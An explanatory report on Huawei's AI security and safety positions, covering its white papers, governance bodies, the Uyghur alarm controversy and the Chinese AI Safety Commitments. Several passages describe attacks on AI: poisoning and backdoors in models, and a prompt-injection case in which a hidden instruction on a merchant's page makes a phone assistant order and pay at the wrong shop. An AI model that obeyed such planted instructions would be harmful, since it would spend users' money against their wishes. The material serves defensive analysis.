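# Huawei's positions on AI safety, security and trustworthy AI

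## What is Huawei's role in AI, and who speaks for it on safety?

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. It makes telecommunications networks, phones, chips, software and car components, and runs a cloud service. Ren Zhengfei founded it in 1987, and its employees own nearly all of it through a share plan held by the company's trade union. *2025 年年度报告*, Huawei's annual report for 2025, lists 213,000 staff and operations in more than 170 countries. The company earned revenue of 880.9 billion yuan (about US$126 billion) that year and spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development (Huawei, 2026).

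Huawei is a full-stack AI provider, supplying every layer from the chip to the tools for building applications. Its white paper *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection* (2019) describes these layers. The Ascend chips, at the bottom, do the arithmetic of training and running models. CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), the layer above, is a library of the basic operations that the chips perform, with tools for writing new ones. MindSpore is the framework developers use to train and run models. ModelArts is a platform for customers who would rather rent these capabilities than assemble them. Huawei also has its own family of large models, Pangu, aimed mainly at industry. In its 2024 annual report, Huawei counted more than 400 uses of Pangu in over 30 industries, including steel and railways.

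Much of this business consists of supplying computing for other developers' models. By its own count, Huawei had 43 mainstream large models pre-trained on its Ascend chips by the end of 2025, and more than 400 open-source models adapted to them. More than 1,800 customers were using its cloud service for AI computing clusters, according to Huawei's English summary of its 2025 report. The accounts do not list AI separately. Computing falls within ICT infrastructure, the largest segment at 375.0 billion yuan, while cloud computing brought in 32.2 billion yuan from outside customers, slightly less than in 2024. Meng Wanzhou, who signed the 2025 report as rotating chairwoman, wrote that hardware should remain the main source of profit.

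### A supplier's view of risk

Huawei reaches the public indirectly through many of its AI customers. A bank or a mining company, for example, buys the machines or rents the platform, brings its own data, and decides what the finished system may do. A company that mainly offers a chatbot, by contrast, has to answer for what its model tells the public. The 2019 white paper sorted the parties to an AI system into data collectors, solution providers, deployers, and consumers or customers. It placed Huawei's own stack among the solution providers, below the application developers.

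From that position, the most immediate risks involve the equipment and the data that passes through it. Someone may steal a model or poison its training data, or a processor may make an undetected error. Whether a customer should use the system to screen job applicants can seem like the customer's problem. This is an inference from Huawei's business, but it fits the company's documents, which repeatedly emphasize protecting systems and dividing responsibilities.

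Huawei also sells security products. In the 2025 report, Huawei says a well-known AI company used Huawei Cloud's security product to fend off more than 2,000 rounds of attacks on its model. The report doesn't name the company, and Huawei is the only source for the result. Still, the example shows that Huawei has a stronger commercial incentive than a chatbot company to describe AI risks as attacks, because it sells products that defend against them.

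The supplier's view does not apply to everything Huawei does. Huawei develops and operates Celia, the assistant on its phones, so it cannot pass responsibility for Celia's behaviour to a deployer. Cars using its driving software had travelled more than 7 billion kilometres in assisted mode by the end of 2025. When Huawei trains a Pangu model, it makes the same kinds of choices about data and behaviour as any other developer.

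### Security, safety and 安全

In this report, AI security means protecting AI systems, models and data from attackers, such as someone trying to steal a model. AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control. An AI agent that wipes a company's records while trying to finish a task is a safety failure. An attacker taking over a self-driving car is a failure of both security and safety. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

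Chinese has one everyday word, 安全 (anquan), for both safety and security, which creates a problem for translators of documents such as the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. The paper is the work of TC260, China's national committee for information security standards. Huawei was one of its 29 institutional authors, alongside Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary, and an annex describes Huawei's own practice. The English version comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its translator explains in a note that "security" suits most of the text and is the default in debatable cases.

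That default matters because the paper covers more than its English title suggests. Its risk chapter begins with new kinds of attack, then discusses dangers in the algorithms themselves and the abuse of AI. It also raises the worry that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves, which an English-speaking researcher would call a safety issue.

The same committee's next major document went the other way. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has "safety" in its English title. Yet its first principle, in SESEC's copy of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), is a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". (SESEC is a European standards project in China.)

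Huawei's texts have the same ambiguity. In the Chinese report for 2025, 安全 appears in the phrases for cyber security (网络安全) and driving safety (驾驶安全), and the AI governance principle 安全与鲁棒 could equally be "security and robustness" or "safety and robustness". The English report for 2024 uses "security alignment" for a technique that most English-language AI companies would call safety alignment. So the English word alone is weak evidence of what Huawei means. The threat under discussion is a better guide. The sense is security when the danger is an attacker, and safety when it is the system's own behaviour or how people use it.

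### Who speaks for the company

Huawei's formal structure for AI safety grew out of its cyber security work. The Global Cyber Security and User Privacy Protection Committee sets direction. Under it, the Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer runs the work and reports to the chief executive. That officer's staff published the 2019 white paper with Shield Lab, a Huawei research laboratory. In the same year, Huawei described a "dual-officer approval" for high-risk businesses, which, as the name indicates, required two officers to agree before such a business could go ahead.

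It is less clear how much of this is still in place. The security chapters of the 2024 and 2025 annual reports don't mention the committee, the global officer or dual-officer approval. The directors' biographies in the 2025 report list the committee only among past posts, with Hu Houkun as a former chair and Zheng Liangcai as a former member. They don't show whether the committee still meets.

The evidence for the officers is better. In April 2025 Ambrose Tang, a deputy managing director at Huawei, gave a presentation on AI that is on the website of Hong Kong's privacy regulator. *網絡安全趨勢與AI輔助業務變革機遇* (Tang, 2025), the slides for the talk, also lists him as Chief Cyber Security and Privacy Officer. The talk covers AI governance, threats to data and applications, and Huawei's own AI security products. At least one senior post of this kind therefore existed in 2025, and its remit included AI.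 It is unclear whether the dual-officer approval is still in place.

More recently, Huawei added a "dedicated task force" to oversee the design, development, deployment and use of AI, according to its 2024 report. The 2025 report describes a similar working group. Neither passage names the members or explains whether they can stop a product. That power matters more than who the members are, because a group that only advises is a much weaker safeguard than an officer who must sign off on a project.

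The leaders above these bodies attract the most attention when they speak. Three deputy chairs, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), Meng Wanzhou and Wang Tao, take six-month turns as rotating chair, who leads the board and its standing committee. Liang Hua is the permanent chairman. Ren Zhengfei, the founder, is a director and the chief executive. He holds only about 0.59% of the company's capital, so his authority comes far more from his position and history than from his shares.

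The board approves Huawei's plans for handling major risks, and a separate supervisory board oversees the directors. Huawei's *Corporate Governance* page also describes this arrangement. One executive is responsible for commercial AI strategy. Yicai Global's *Huawei Entrusts Richard Yu With Another Executive Role to Oversee AI Strategy* reported in September 2025 that an internal letter had put Yu, head of the consumer business, in charge of the Investment Review Board and with it the company's AI strategy.

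None of these titles refers to AI safety. Someone looking for Huawei's position has to combine papers from a cyber security office with speeches by the company's senior executives, and the two carry different weight. A white paper has probably passed through internal review. An executive's remark in an interview may be more candid, but it doesn't necessarily bind anyone else in the company.

### AI risk in the annual reports

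In the 2024 report, Huawei deals with AI risk mainly in the chapter on cyber security and privacy, where it says it built its AI governance on top of its existing security and privacy system. It lists five "guardrails" for large models, covering data, models, content, applications, and operations and maintenance. In a separate paragraph in a section on management reform, Huawei concedes that AI brings ethical and governance challenges and mentions six AI governance principles without listing them. The report's list of material sustainability topics, the issues Huawei treats as most significant, has no separate entry for AI.

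The 2025 report keeps AI in the security chapter but gives it more room. Huawei now prints a diagram of an AI governance framework that follows a system from first concept to retirement, and it names the six principles:

- AI works with people and serves them
- security (or safety) and robustness
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- data governance and privacy protection
- traceability and accountability

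Huawei also says that its AI business follows ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This is a weaker claim than saying the business is certified to the standard. The report's long list of third-party certifications and assessments doesn't include ISO 42001, though the list ends with "etc." and may be incomplete.

The other clear change concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. For Celia and its self-managing telecom networks, Huawei describes security measures against people who try to hijack an agent, including detection of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read) and checks for abnormal steps in the agent's plan. In the research chapter, Huawei claims to have a method that identifies risky steps in an agent's task and blocks the most dangerous operations 99.9% of the time.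 This is closer to safety in the strict sense, because the danger comes from the agent's own unpredictability and not from an attacker. Huawei does not explain there which operations it counted or how it tested the method, so the claim shows what the company is working on but is little evidence of how well the method works.

In its 2024 report, Huawei said it hoped to help bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would be "accurate, adaptable, creative, and efficient", but it did not include "safe" among these qualities. The matching passage in the 2025 report drops AGI and refers instead to several forms of intelligence and open systems for agents.

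The 2025 report also mentions AI under strategic risk, where Huawei notes its ethical and governance challenges in a single sentence, just before discussing American pressure on the company. That chapter defines risk as anything that could seriously affect Huawei's survival, reputation, finances or long-term development, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it affects the company. Meng is more positive about AI in her opening letter. She writes that it may be the last technological transformation in human history and concludes that Huawei must seize the opportunity.

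Neither security chapter discusses humans losing control of an AI system or reports a test of a Pangu model for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 chapter does cover misuse, namely AI-assisted cyberattacks and telephone fraud. Huawei's annual reports are written for customers, lenders and regulators, so these gaps do not prove that the company does no such work, but they do show which AI risks it considers worth reporting to those readers.

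### The main documents

The dates of the 2018 and 2024 white papers below come from Huawei's own list of its security publications.

- October 2018: Huawei's *AI Security White Paper*, a technical account of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It is good evidence of what the company was worried about at the time.
- September 2019: *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection*, part position paper and part description of Huawei's internal governance. Outsiders have no easy way to check the second part.
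- October 2019: the national standardisation white paper. With 29 institutional authors, it shows what Huawei was willing to put its name to, and only the annex on Huawei's practice is specific to the company.
- September 2024: *Security for AI Systems*, Huawei's fullest statement of method. It is evidence of intended practice.
- December 2024: the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by 17 Chinese companies. A pledge is evidence of a promise, and keeping it is a separate matter.
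- 2025 and March 2026: the annual reports for 2024 and 2025. KPMG audited the financial statements, which leaves the claims about AI governance outside its opinion. For the 2025 report and its sustainability addendum, Huawei also engaged the standards body BSI as an outside verifier, with an opinion due in July 2026.
- 2026: remarks by Huawei's leaders on the risks of advanced AI. These are the most direct evidence of what individuals think and the least formal evidence of company policy.

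## What do Huawei's white papers say makes AI secure and trustworthy?

Huawei published its *AI Security White Paper* in October 2018, when most commercial AI recognised images or speech, or made predictions from tables of data. The paper aimed to protect models and data so that attackers could not change a system's answers or steal its training data. Huawei traced the problem to a lack of explainability. Nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its answers, and attackers exploit that.

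### Four attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, in ways that people don't notice but that change the model's answer. Huawei cites an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, who modified traffic signs so that a recognition system classified a "No Entry" sign as a 45 km speed limit. Attackers don't need to see inside the model. They may be able to query it many times, train a substitute model on its answers, and use the substitute to prepare the altered inputs.

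Poisoning happens during training. Many systems keep retraining on fresh data, which lets attackers slip in crafted samples. Huawei's example, from a study by Jagielski and colleagues, is an AI that recommends drug doses. Adding 8% malicious training data changed the suggested dose by 75% for half the patients.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Backdoors are hard to find because a neural network is made up of numbers, with no source code to inspect.

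In model extraction, an attacker queries an online service until they can copy the model or recover some of its training data. The owner loses valuable property, and the attacker can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks.

### Three layers of defence

Huawei's first layer, attack mitigation, uses a specific countermeasure for each known attack. Developers can counter evasion by generating altered inputs and training the model to handle them. They can counter poisoning by filtering the training data, looking for statistical outliers, or training several models on different data so that one contaminated set has less effect. Pruning neurons that normal operation doesn't need may remove a backdoor. Adding noise during training makes it harder to extract private data, and a watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen copy of the model.

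Huawei acknowledges that the defences against evasion work only in specific scenarios and "cannot completely defend against all adversarial examples" (inputs altered to fool a model). It also mentions an attack that succeeded 100% of the time and got past most defences. The countermeasures come largely from academic research, and Huawei gives no results from testing them on its own products.

The next layer, model security, is meant to help against unanticipated attacks. Developers test the model before release, try to verify mathematically that its outputs stay within a safe range, and make its reasoning easier to explain. Huawei concedes that verification is slow and can't cover every case. It believes a principled defence has to wait until researchers fully understand how deep neural networks work.

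Architecture security starts from the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong anyway. It has four parts:

- Isolation separates the model from the part of the system that acts. The model only makes suggestions, and the system lets through only authorised ones.
- Detection watches for attacks and hands control to a person when the risk is high.
- Failsafe switches to fixed rules or manual work when the model's certainty falls below a threshold.
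- Redundancy uses several models, so that one mistake doesn't settle the outcome.

This layer has aged best, because it doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance and it also helps with accidents.

In the drug-dose case, data filtering and outlier checks should catch the malicious records before training. If they fail, the architecture has to stop the bad dose. Huawei writes that a medical system should reply "Consult the doctor" if it can't give a definite medicine and dose or if it detects a possible attack. But a model trained on poisoned records may recommend the wrong dose with high confidence, and a certainty threshold won't stop it then. Huawei doesn't discuss this problem. Redundancy is the better defence against it, provided the second model learned from different records.

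Huawei gives one short paragraph, at the end of the chapter on defence, to the problems that AI safety researchers often start from. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei and colleagues on harmful side effects, safe exploration and reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Huawei calls these "security challenges", perhaps because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and leaves them to future research.

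### Seven objectives and five capability levels

A year later, in *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection*, Huawei moved from attacks to governance. It set seven objectives:

- System security and controllability: the system is robust and stable, adapts to change, and can prove its security.
- Transparency and traceability: people can understand the system's logic and reconstruct what it did.
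- Privacy protection: the handling of personal data complies with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and other applicable laws.
- Fairness: the system avoids bias and discrimination, and people can challenge its decisions.
- Data management: the data is accurate, complete, available and confidential.
- Competence: the supplier specifies the skills needed to run the AI, and those who develop and deploy it have them.
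- Deployment objective assurance: the use is lawful, fair and secure, involves no misuse, and fits the intended purpose.

In 2018, Huawei had treated fairness as a side issue, discussing it as a reason to make models explainable. Making fairness an objective matters because a system that resists every attack can still discriminate.

Huawei also matched safeguards to what the AI does. It sorted applications into five levels of increasing risk, and a system must meet the safeguards for its own level and every level below it.

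| Capability level | Safeguard | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Trustworthy and controllable data sharing | Filtering out poisoned data; adding noise to hide individuals |
| Description or diagnosis | Model self-protection | Defences against altered inputs and model theft |
| Prediction | Explainable results | Simpler models; explanations produced after training |
| Assisted decision | Traceable system | Labels on data; signatures and watermarks on models |
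| Automated decision or action | Continuous adaptation to changing conditions | Several models that check one another; fallback to fixed rules |

This scale's weakness is that it measures a system's autonomy but not how much harm its mistakes could do, so a program that picks the next song by itself ranks above one that advises a surgeon.

Software that recommends a dose to a doctor would count as an assisted decision, so it has to be traceable and explainable, and its data needs protection. Huawei warns that someone could infer a patient's genetic information from the recommended dose. If the hospital connects the software to a pump that delivers the drug, the software would count as an automated action and also need a fallback.

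In 2019 Huawei listed fallback only at the top level, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, where "Consult the doctor" was advice for an AI-assisted system. For systems that decide with human help, Huawei asked in 2019 for a recording module that stores inputs and outputs, so that people can find out what went wrong. A hospital would want both, because a fallback might prevent a wrong dose, and a recording would help investigators after a patient had received one.

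### Who is responsible for what

Huawei argues that responsibility for AI should be shared because an AI product depends on many companies, defects in their parts can interact, and users can't easily tell whose part failed. Its shared responsibility model therefore gives each party its own duties. The last column of the table below applies these duties to the dosing system.

| Role | Duties in Huawei's model | In the dosing system |
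|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Improve AI laws and standards; clarify responsibilities | Settle who is liable for a wrong dose |
| Data collectors | Collect data lawfully; ensure its quality and security | Keep malicious records out of the patient data |
| Full-stack providers, such as Huawei | Make the chips, software framework and preset models secure; make preset models explainable | Protect the training platform and any ready-made model supplied |
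| Application developers | Choose, customise and update models | Train and test the dosing model; build in "Consult the doctor" |
| Deployers | Ensure the system meets its objectives; control risks in operation | The hospital monitors the doses and suspends the system if they look wrong |
| Consumers and customers | Follow instructions; give authorisation | Doctors use the tool as directed; patients consent to the use of their data |

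Everyone is responsible for privacy, data management and competence, so although the poisoned records are mainly the data collector's failure, the hospital, the developer and Huawei also have some duty to manage data. Huawei doesn't explain how to divide the blame when several parties fall short. At the launch, Huawei (2019) said the model gave "accountability across five roles", not counting lawmakers, but the paper offers the list of duties "for reference purposes".

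Huawei Cloud's *Shared Responsibilities*, a page for users of its ModelArts platform that was online in December 2025, gives customers "full responsibility" for securing the applications they build, including large language models. Customers must also consider physical safety if an application controls a machine. Huawei looks after the data centres, computing, storage and networks, and manages more of the resources in one of the service's two versions. The page does not repeat the 2019 duty to make preset models explainable and robust. A hospital that built its dosing tool on ModelArts would be responsible for much more than the 2019 table suggests.

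### The Uyghur alarm

The dosing system does harm when it fails, but surveillance is a harder test of Huawei's model because it can do harm even when everything works as designed.

IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (December 2020) revealed a confidential test report that Huawei had left on its public website. IPVM is an American research and news organisation that covers the surveillance industry. The report, dated 8 January 2018, described a joint test with Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company. Huawei had checked dozens of functions of Megvii's software, including a "Uyghur alarm", which it marked as passed. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese authorities have detained in large numbers in Xinjiang. Harwell and Dou (2020) reported in their Washington Post article, *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police*, that the system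 could send these alarms to government authorities.

Huawei had provided the servers, storage, network equipment, cloud platform and cameras, and Megvii had provided the recognition software. In the 2019 model's terms, Huawei was the infrastructure provider and Megvii was the application developer. The test report doesn't identify a deployer, but the obvious one would be a police force.

Huawei defended itself along the same lines, telling IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application and that it supplied only general-purpose products, not custom algorithms. IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain that nobody had used the system, but published no reply. Huawei's French subsidiary said it wasn't involved in the application layers that determine how the technology is used. Huawei also called the report's language "completely unacceptable", according to the Washington Post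 follow-up excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei built multiple products touted as capable of identifying ethnicity, documents show*.

On 15 December Huawei went further, saying that it opposed using technology for ethnic discrimination, did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and was investigating. IPVM asked to hear the outcome. It was still updating its article in October 2021, but none of the updates includes any findings.

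As the roles are worded, the 2019 duties on fairness and misuse would have bound mostly the police rather than Huawei. Huawei doesn't assign fairness to any role by name. It makes the deployer responsible for preventing misuse, under deployment objective assurance, with support from the application developer. The infrastructure provider has to make its layers secure, robust and explainable, and a Uyghur alarm could meet all of those requirements. The duty not to misuse the system would then fall to the police force that wanted the alarm, which has the least reason to observe it.

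Two passages in the 2019 paper could also bind the supplier. Huawei writes that all parties must work together towards the seven objectives, which include fairness. It also promises never to accept "any request to use Huawei products for malicious purposes", and says it would rather close the business. Read literally, that promise applies whichever layer Huawei supplies. But Huawei does not define "malicious" or describe how it would assess such a request, and IPVM notes that software of this kind is legal in China. The promise therefore depends on Huawei's own judgement of its customers.

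The test took place before either white paper came out, so it did not violate the 2019 model. But it exposes a gap in that model, which includes no duty for a supplier that checks a partner's application and certifies that it works.

A 2018 patent application makes it harder to see Huawei as only an infrastructure provider. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied that July to patent a way of identifying pedestrians by attributes that included race, with Han and Uighur as the examples, as The Next Web (2021) reported. Huawei said the reference should never have been in the application and, according to BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, planned to ask for permission to delete it. The application does not prove that anyone built the system. However, Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report for the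 Uyghur Tribunal, explains that developers have to build ethnicity detection separately from face recognition, probably with thousands of hours of work to assemble and label Uyghur faces.

The strongest evidence against the "general-purpose" defence is Huawei's sales material. The Washington Post's *Documents link Huawei to China surveillance programs* (2021) drew on more than 100 Huawei presentations. In them, Huawei pitched ways for authorities to identify people by voice, monitor "political individuals of interest" and manage prisoners' ideological re-education and labour schedules. The presentations don't show that anyone bought these systems. But a company that proposes a use to its customer has helped to choose that use, and can't reasonably leave all responsibility for it with the deployer.

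### Language models and agents

The 2018 and 2019 papers predate ChatGPT and don't cover large language models or today's agents. Huawei lists a newer white paper, *Security for AI Systems*, dated 18 September 2024, but the entry gives only the title and date, so it is unclear whether the paper covers either subject. Documents from 2025 are clearer on both.

A slide in Tang's April 2025 presentation in Hong Kong shows how someone can slow a language model down with a specially evolved string of characters. The model, Baichuan2 13B, took 0.947 seconds to answer a random string and 61.742 seconds to answer the evolved one. An attacker who keeps sending such strings can block the service for everyone else.

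In Tang's example of an agent, a user asks a phone assistant to order a pizza from a particular restaurant. Another merchant has hidden an instruction in its page telling the assistant to order only there. The assistant passes the page to its language model, which can't reliably tell the user's instructions from the page's contents, and places the order with the wrong merchant. If the user has allowed small payments without a password, the assistant may also pay that merchant. This is the 2018 idea of a manipulated input, but the result is now an action, not just a wrong label. Most of the threats in the talk still come from an attacker, although Tang also advises companies to prepare emergency plans for AI errors.

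Huawei (2025) took up language models again that September, in a technical white paper on the security of computing infrastructure. Sean Yang, Huawei's Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer, who had presented the 2019 paper, wrote one of the forewords. A cloud service normally has to decrypt a user's request before a model can process it. Huawei's solution is a sealed area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment. Model weights, user data and intermediate results stay inside it during training and use, where other users and even administrators cannot reach them. Remote attestation lets customers check that the machine and its software are genuine. These measures protect a language model as a valuable asset but do not affect whether it gives dangerous advice. The paper has no chapter on model behaviour or agents.

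Huawei is also named on two broader joint white papers. China Telecom released one on AI agent security with Huawei, Ant Group, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and others, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced in *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). It traces the risks through an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, proposes 33 measures, and divides responsibilities among the parties involved. China Unicom's 2025 white paper on AI safety governance, which Huawei co-authored, discusses large models and mentions agents. Neither paper shows which measures Huawei uses in its own products.

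In January 2026, Huawei's public web page on AI security, *AI-Self Security*, still repeated the 2018 text, with the same four attacks and three layers of defence. It did not mention language models or agents, and it left out the paragraph on reward hacking.

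## What did Huawei promise in the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, and has it kept the promise?

In December 2024, Huawei and 16 other Chinese companies signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks, and do safety research. Huawei has done public work on several of these, especially infrastructure, but there is too little evidence about how it tests its Pangu models to say whether it has kept the whole promise.

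### Who organised it and who signed

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, drafted the pledge. It released the text through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body, according to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. CAICT's president is also the AIIA's secretary-general.

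Huawei Technologies is on the list of first signatories at the end of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), of which a Georgetown University database keeps an unofficial English copy. The other 16 were:

- the internet companies Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance's Volcano Engine
- the model developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI
- the AI and security companies 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, which was Huawei's partner in the "Uyghur alarm" test
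- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, dates the commitments to 24 December and also names Huawei as a signatory. The evidence that Huawei signed therefore comes from the organiser's list and other people's reports, not from Huawei itself. It is still good evidence, since Huawei could easily have objected if the list was wrong.

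A Chinese company that worries little about AI risk may still sign such a pledge early to prepare for regulation it expects anyway. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the ministry's backing makes the pledge matter more to regulators. AIIA working groups produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

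### The six commitments

The middle column of this table condenses the pledge. The last column lists what someone outside the company could use to check it.

| Commitment | What a signatory must do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | Name a leader for AI safety and security; set up specialised teams; set "realistic" risk baselines; manage risk throughout development and deployment; take precautions with open-source releases | Whether the company names the leader and publishes the baselines |
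| Model testing | Have experts attack each model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) before every release or update | Published test results; an outsider's own tests of models that are openly available |
| Data protection | Detect and deal with poisoned training data; encrypt operational data and control access to it; stop models revealing data without authorisation | Certificates, audits and reports of breaches |
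| Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare a response to incidents | Disclosed vulnerabilities and the speed of repairs |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures; explain what a model can do, where it is suitable, its limits and its risks | The company's model documentation and terms of service |
| Safety research | Assess risks in frontier applications, such as agents and robots; share the findings | Papers, code and data |

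The English version often translates 安全 as "safety and security", which fits, since the commitments cover both attackers and the models' own behaviour.

Each company sets its own risk baselines, and the pledge does not explicitly require companies to publish them. A company could set very lenient baselines and truthfully report that it had met them.

The testing commitment has a similar gap. Signatories promise to give priority to testing large models in healthcare, industry, education, finance and law. If a hospital wanted to build the drug-dosing tool from the previous section on a Pangu model, Huawei would have to test the model but would not have to show the hospital the results. The transparency commitment would entitle the hospital to a description of the model's limits and risks, but a few lines in a service agreement might satisfy that commitment.

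Signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the pledge has no complaints procedure, outside auditor or penalty.

### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

Sixteen companies from several countries had made a similar pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer argues that the two pledges converge. Both commit their signatories to red-teaming, openness about what their models can and can't do, and internal structures for managing risk. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also suggests that China often starts a domestic initiative shortly before joining an international one.

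He is right about procedures, since a company that already runs a red team and publishes model documentation could use much of that work for either pledge.

The central idea of the Seoul Commitments, however, is the risk threshold. A company decides in advance how dangerous a model may become, such as how much it may help someone build a biological weapon, and what to do if a model gets close to that point. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks setting out their thresholds in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

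The closest thing in the Chinese pledge to a Seoul threshold is the "risk baseline". The pledge doesn't connect it to any particular catastrophe or to a decision to stop, and signatories don't have to publish a framework. If Huawei found that a new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, it would have to identify the risk and have measures for reducing it. It could then release the model with much of the danger remaining and still comply with the letter of the pledge, whereas a Seoul signatory whose threshold covered cyberattacks would break its commitment by doing so.

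The Chinese pledge is more detailed on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer says this is because the Chinese government wants AI to boost the economy and may see red lines as too restrictive. The emphasis suits Huawei because its white papers were already about protecting data and infrastructure, and it sells products for both. The pledge doesn't commit Huawei to abandoning a model it can't make safe, which would have been the most burdensome promise for the company.

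Stronger wording doesn't guarantee better compliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) called compliance with the Seoul Commitments patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

Huawei was not one of those signatories. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. CAICT counted 20 signatories in all by September 2025. The European Commission's first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in August 2025, did not include Huawei or any other Chinese company.

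American companies have since also promised independent checks on their work. In September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia were among those who signed an agreement at the White House, according to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) on 央广网, China National Radio's website. The agreement provides for internal controls, a team to run them, an independent outside assessor, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes any problems. This pledge is voluntary too and has no penalties. But the Chinese signatories have not promised even an outside assessor, which leaves Huawei to judge its own compliance.

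### What happened after the signing

CAICT soon asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, Concordia AI reported. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, so CAICT was nudging companies towards the Seoul approach, which the pledge doesn't require.

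In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, hosted the launch of a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, on research, gained a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, and a new seventh commitment covered international cooperation.

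The revised text, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), also drops the 2024 wording in which signatories promised to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. That wording was the closest the pledge came to addressing the danger of humans losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that the new text puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but doesn't define the risks this covers. CAICT's president was more specific in his own remarks at the conference, warning that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

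It is unclear whether the revised version applies to Huawei. CnAISDA issued it in the name of its members, and Concordia AI's list of founding members includes no companies. The safest reading is that Huawei has made the original six commitments.

Five more companies signed in 2025: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. That brought the total to 22, which was unchanged in CAICT's January 2026 report.

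In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under the commitments, and CAICT and the AIIA posted 43 practices on a public website. The practices covered team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency responses. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies, so the disclosures did not settle whether companies were keeping their word.

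At least four of the 22 signatories did not take part. CAICT's report doesn't list the 18 that did, so it doesn't show whether Huawei was one of them. The report describes work by Tencent, Alibaba, iFlytek, Ant and China Mobile, among others, but gives no example from Huawei. This could just reflect which companies helped with the report, since CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and China Mobile for their support.

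CAICT also leaves verification for the future. It suggests that tests, regulatory sandboxes and work with third parties could confirm that companies' disclosures are true. Until that happens, even a detailed disclosure from Huawei would be self-reported.

### Huawei's follow-through

The AI task force in Huawei's annual reports is the best evidence that the company has a structure for safety teams. The governance diagram in the 2025 report sets no capability threshold at which Huawei would hold back a model, so it is not a frontier safety framework.

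The evidence on infrastructure is stronger. Huawei published a white paper on securing computing infrastructure in 2025, and it has also helped to write standards. It led the drafting of the first standard on security requirements for AI computing platforms from the European standards body ETSI, published in June 2026, according to *华为牵头制定！ETSI发布首个AI计算平台安全要求国际标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site ITBear科技资讯. Huawei Cloud also helped to draft a Chinese safety standard for generative AI, alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and several universities, according to the list of drafters in CSET's translation. This work shows that Huawei has expertise and influence, but not that its own products meet the standards.

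Model testing is where evidence is most needed, and the security chapters of Huawei's annual reports, as noted earlier, don't supply it for Pangu.

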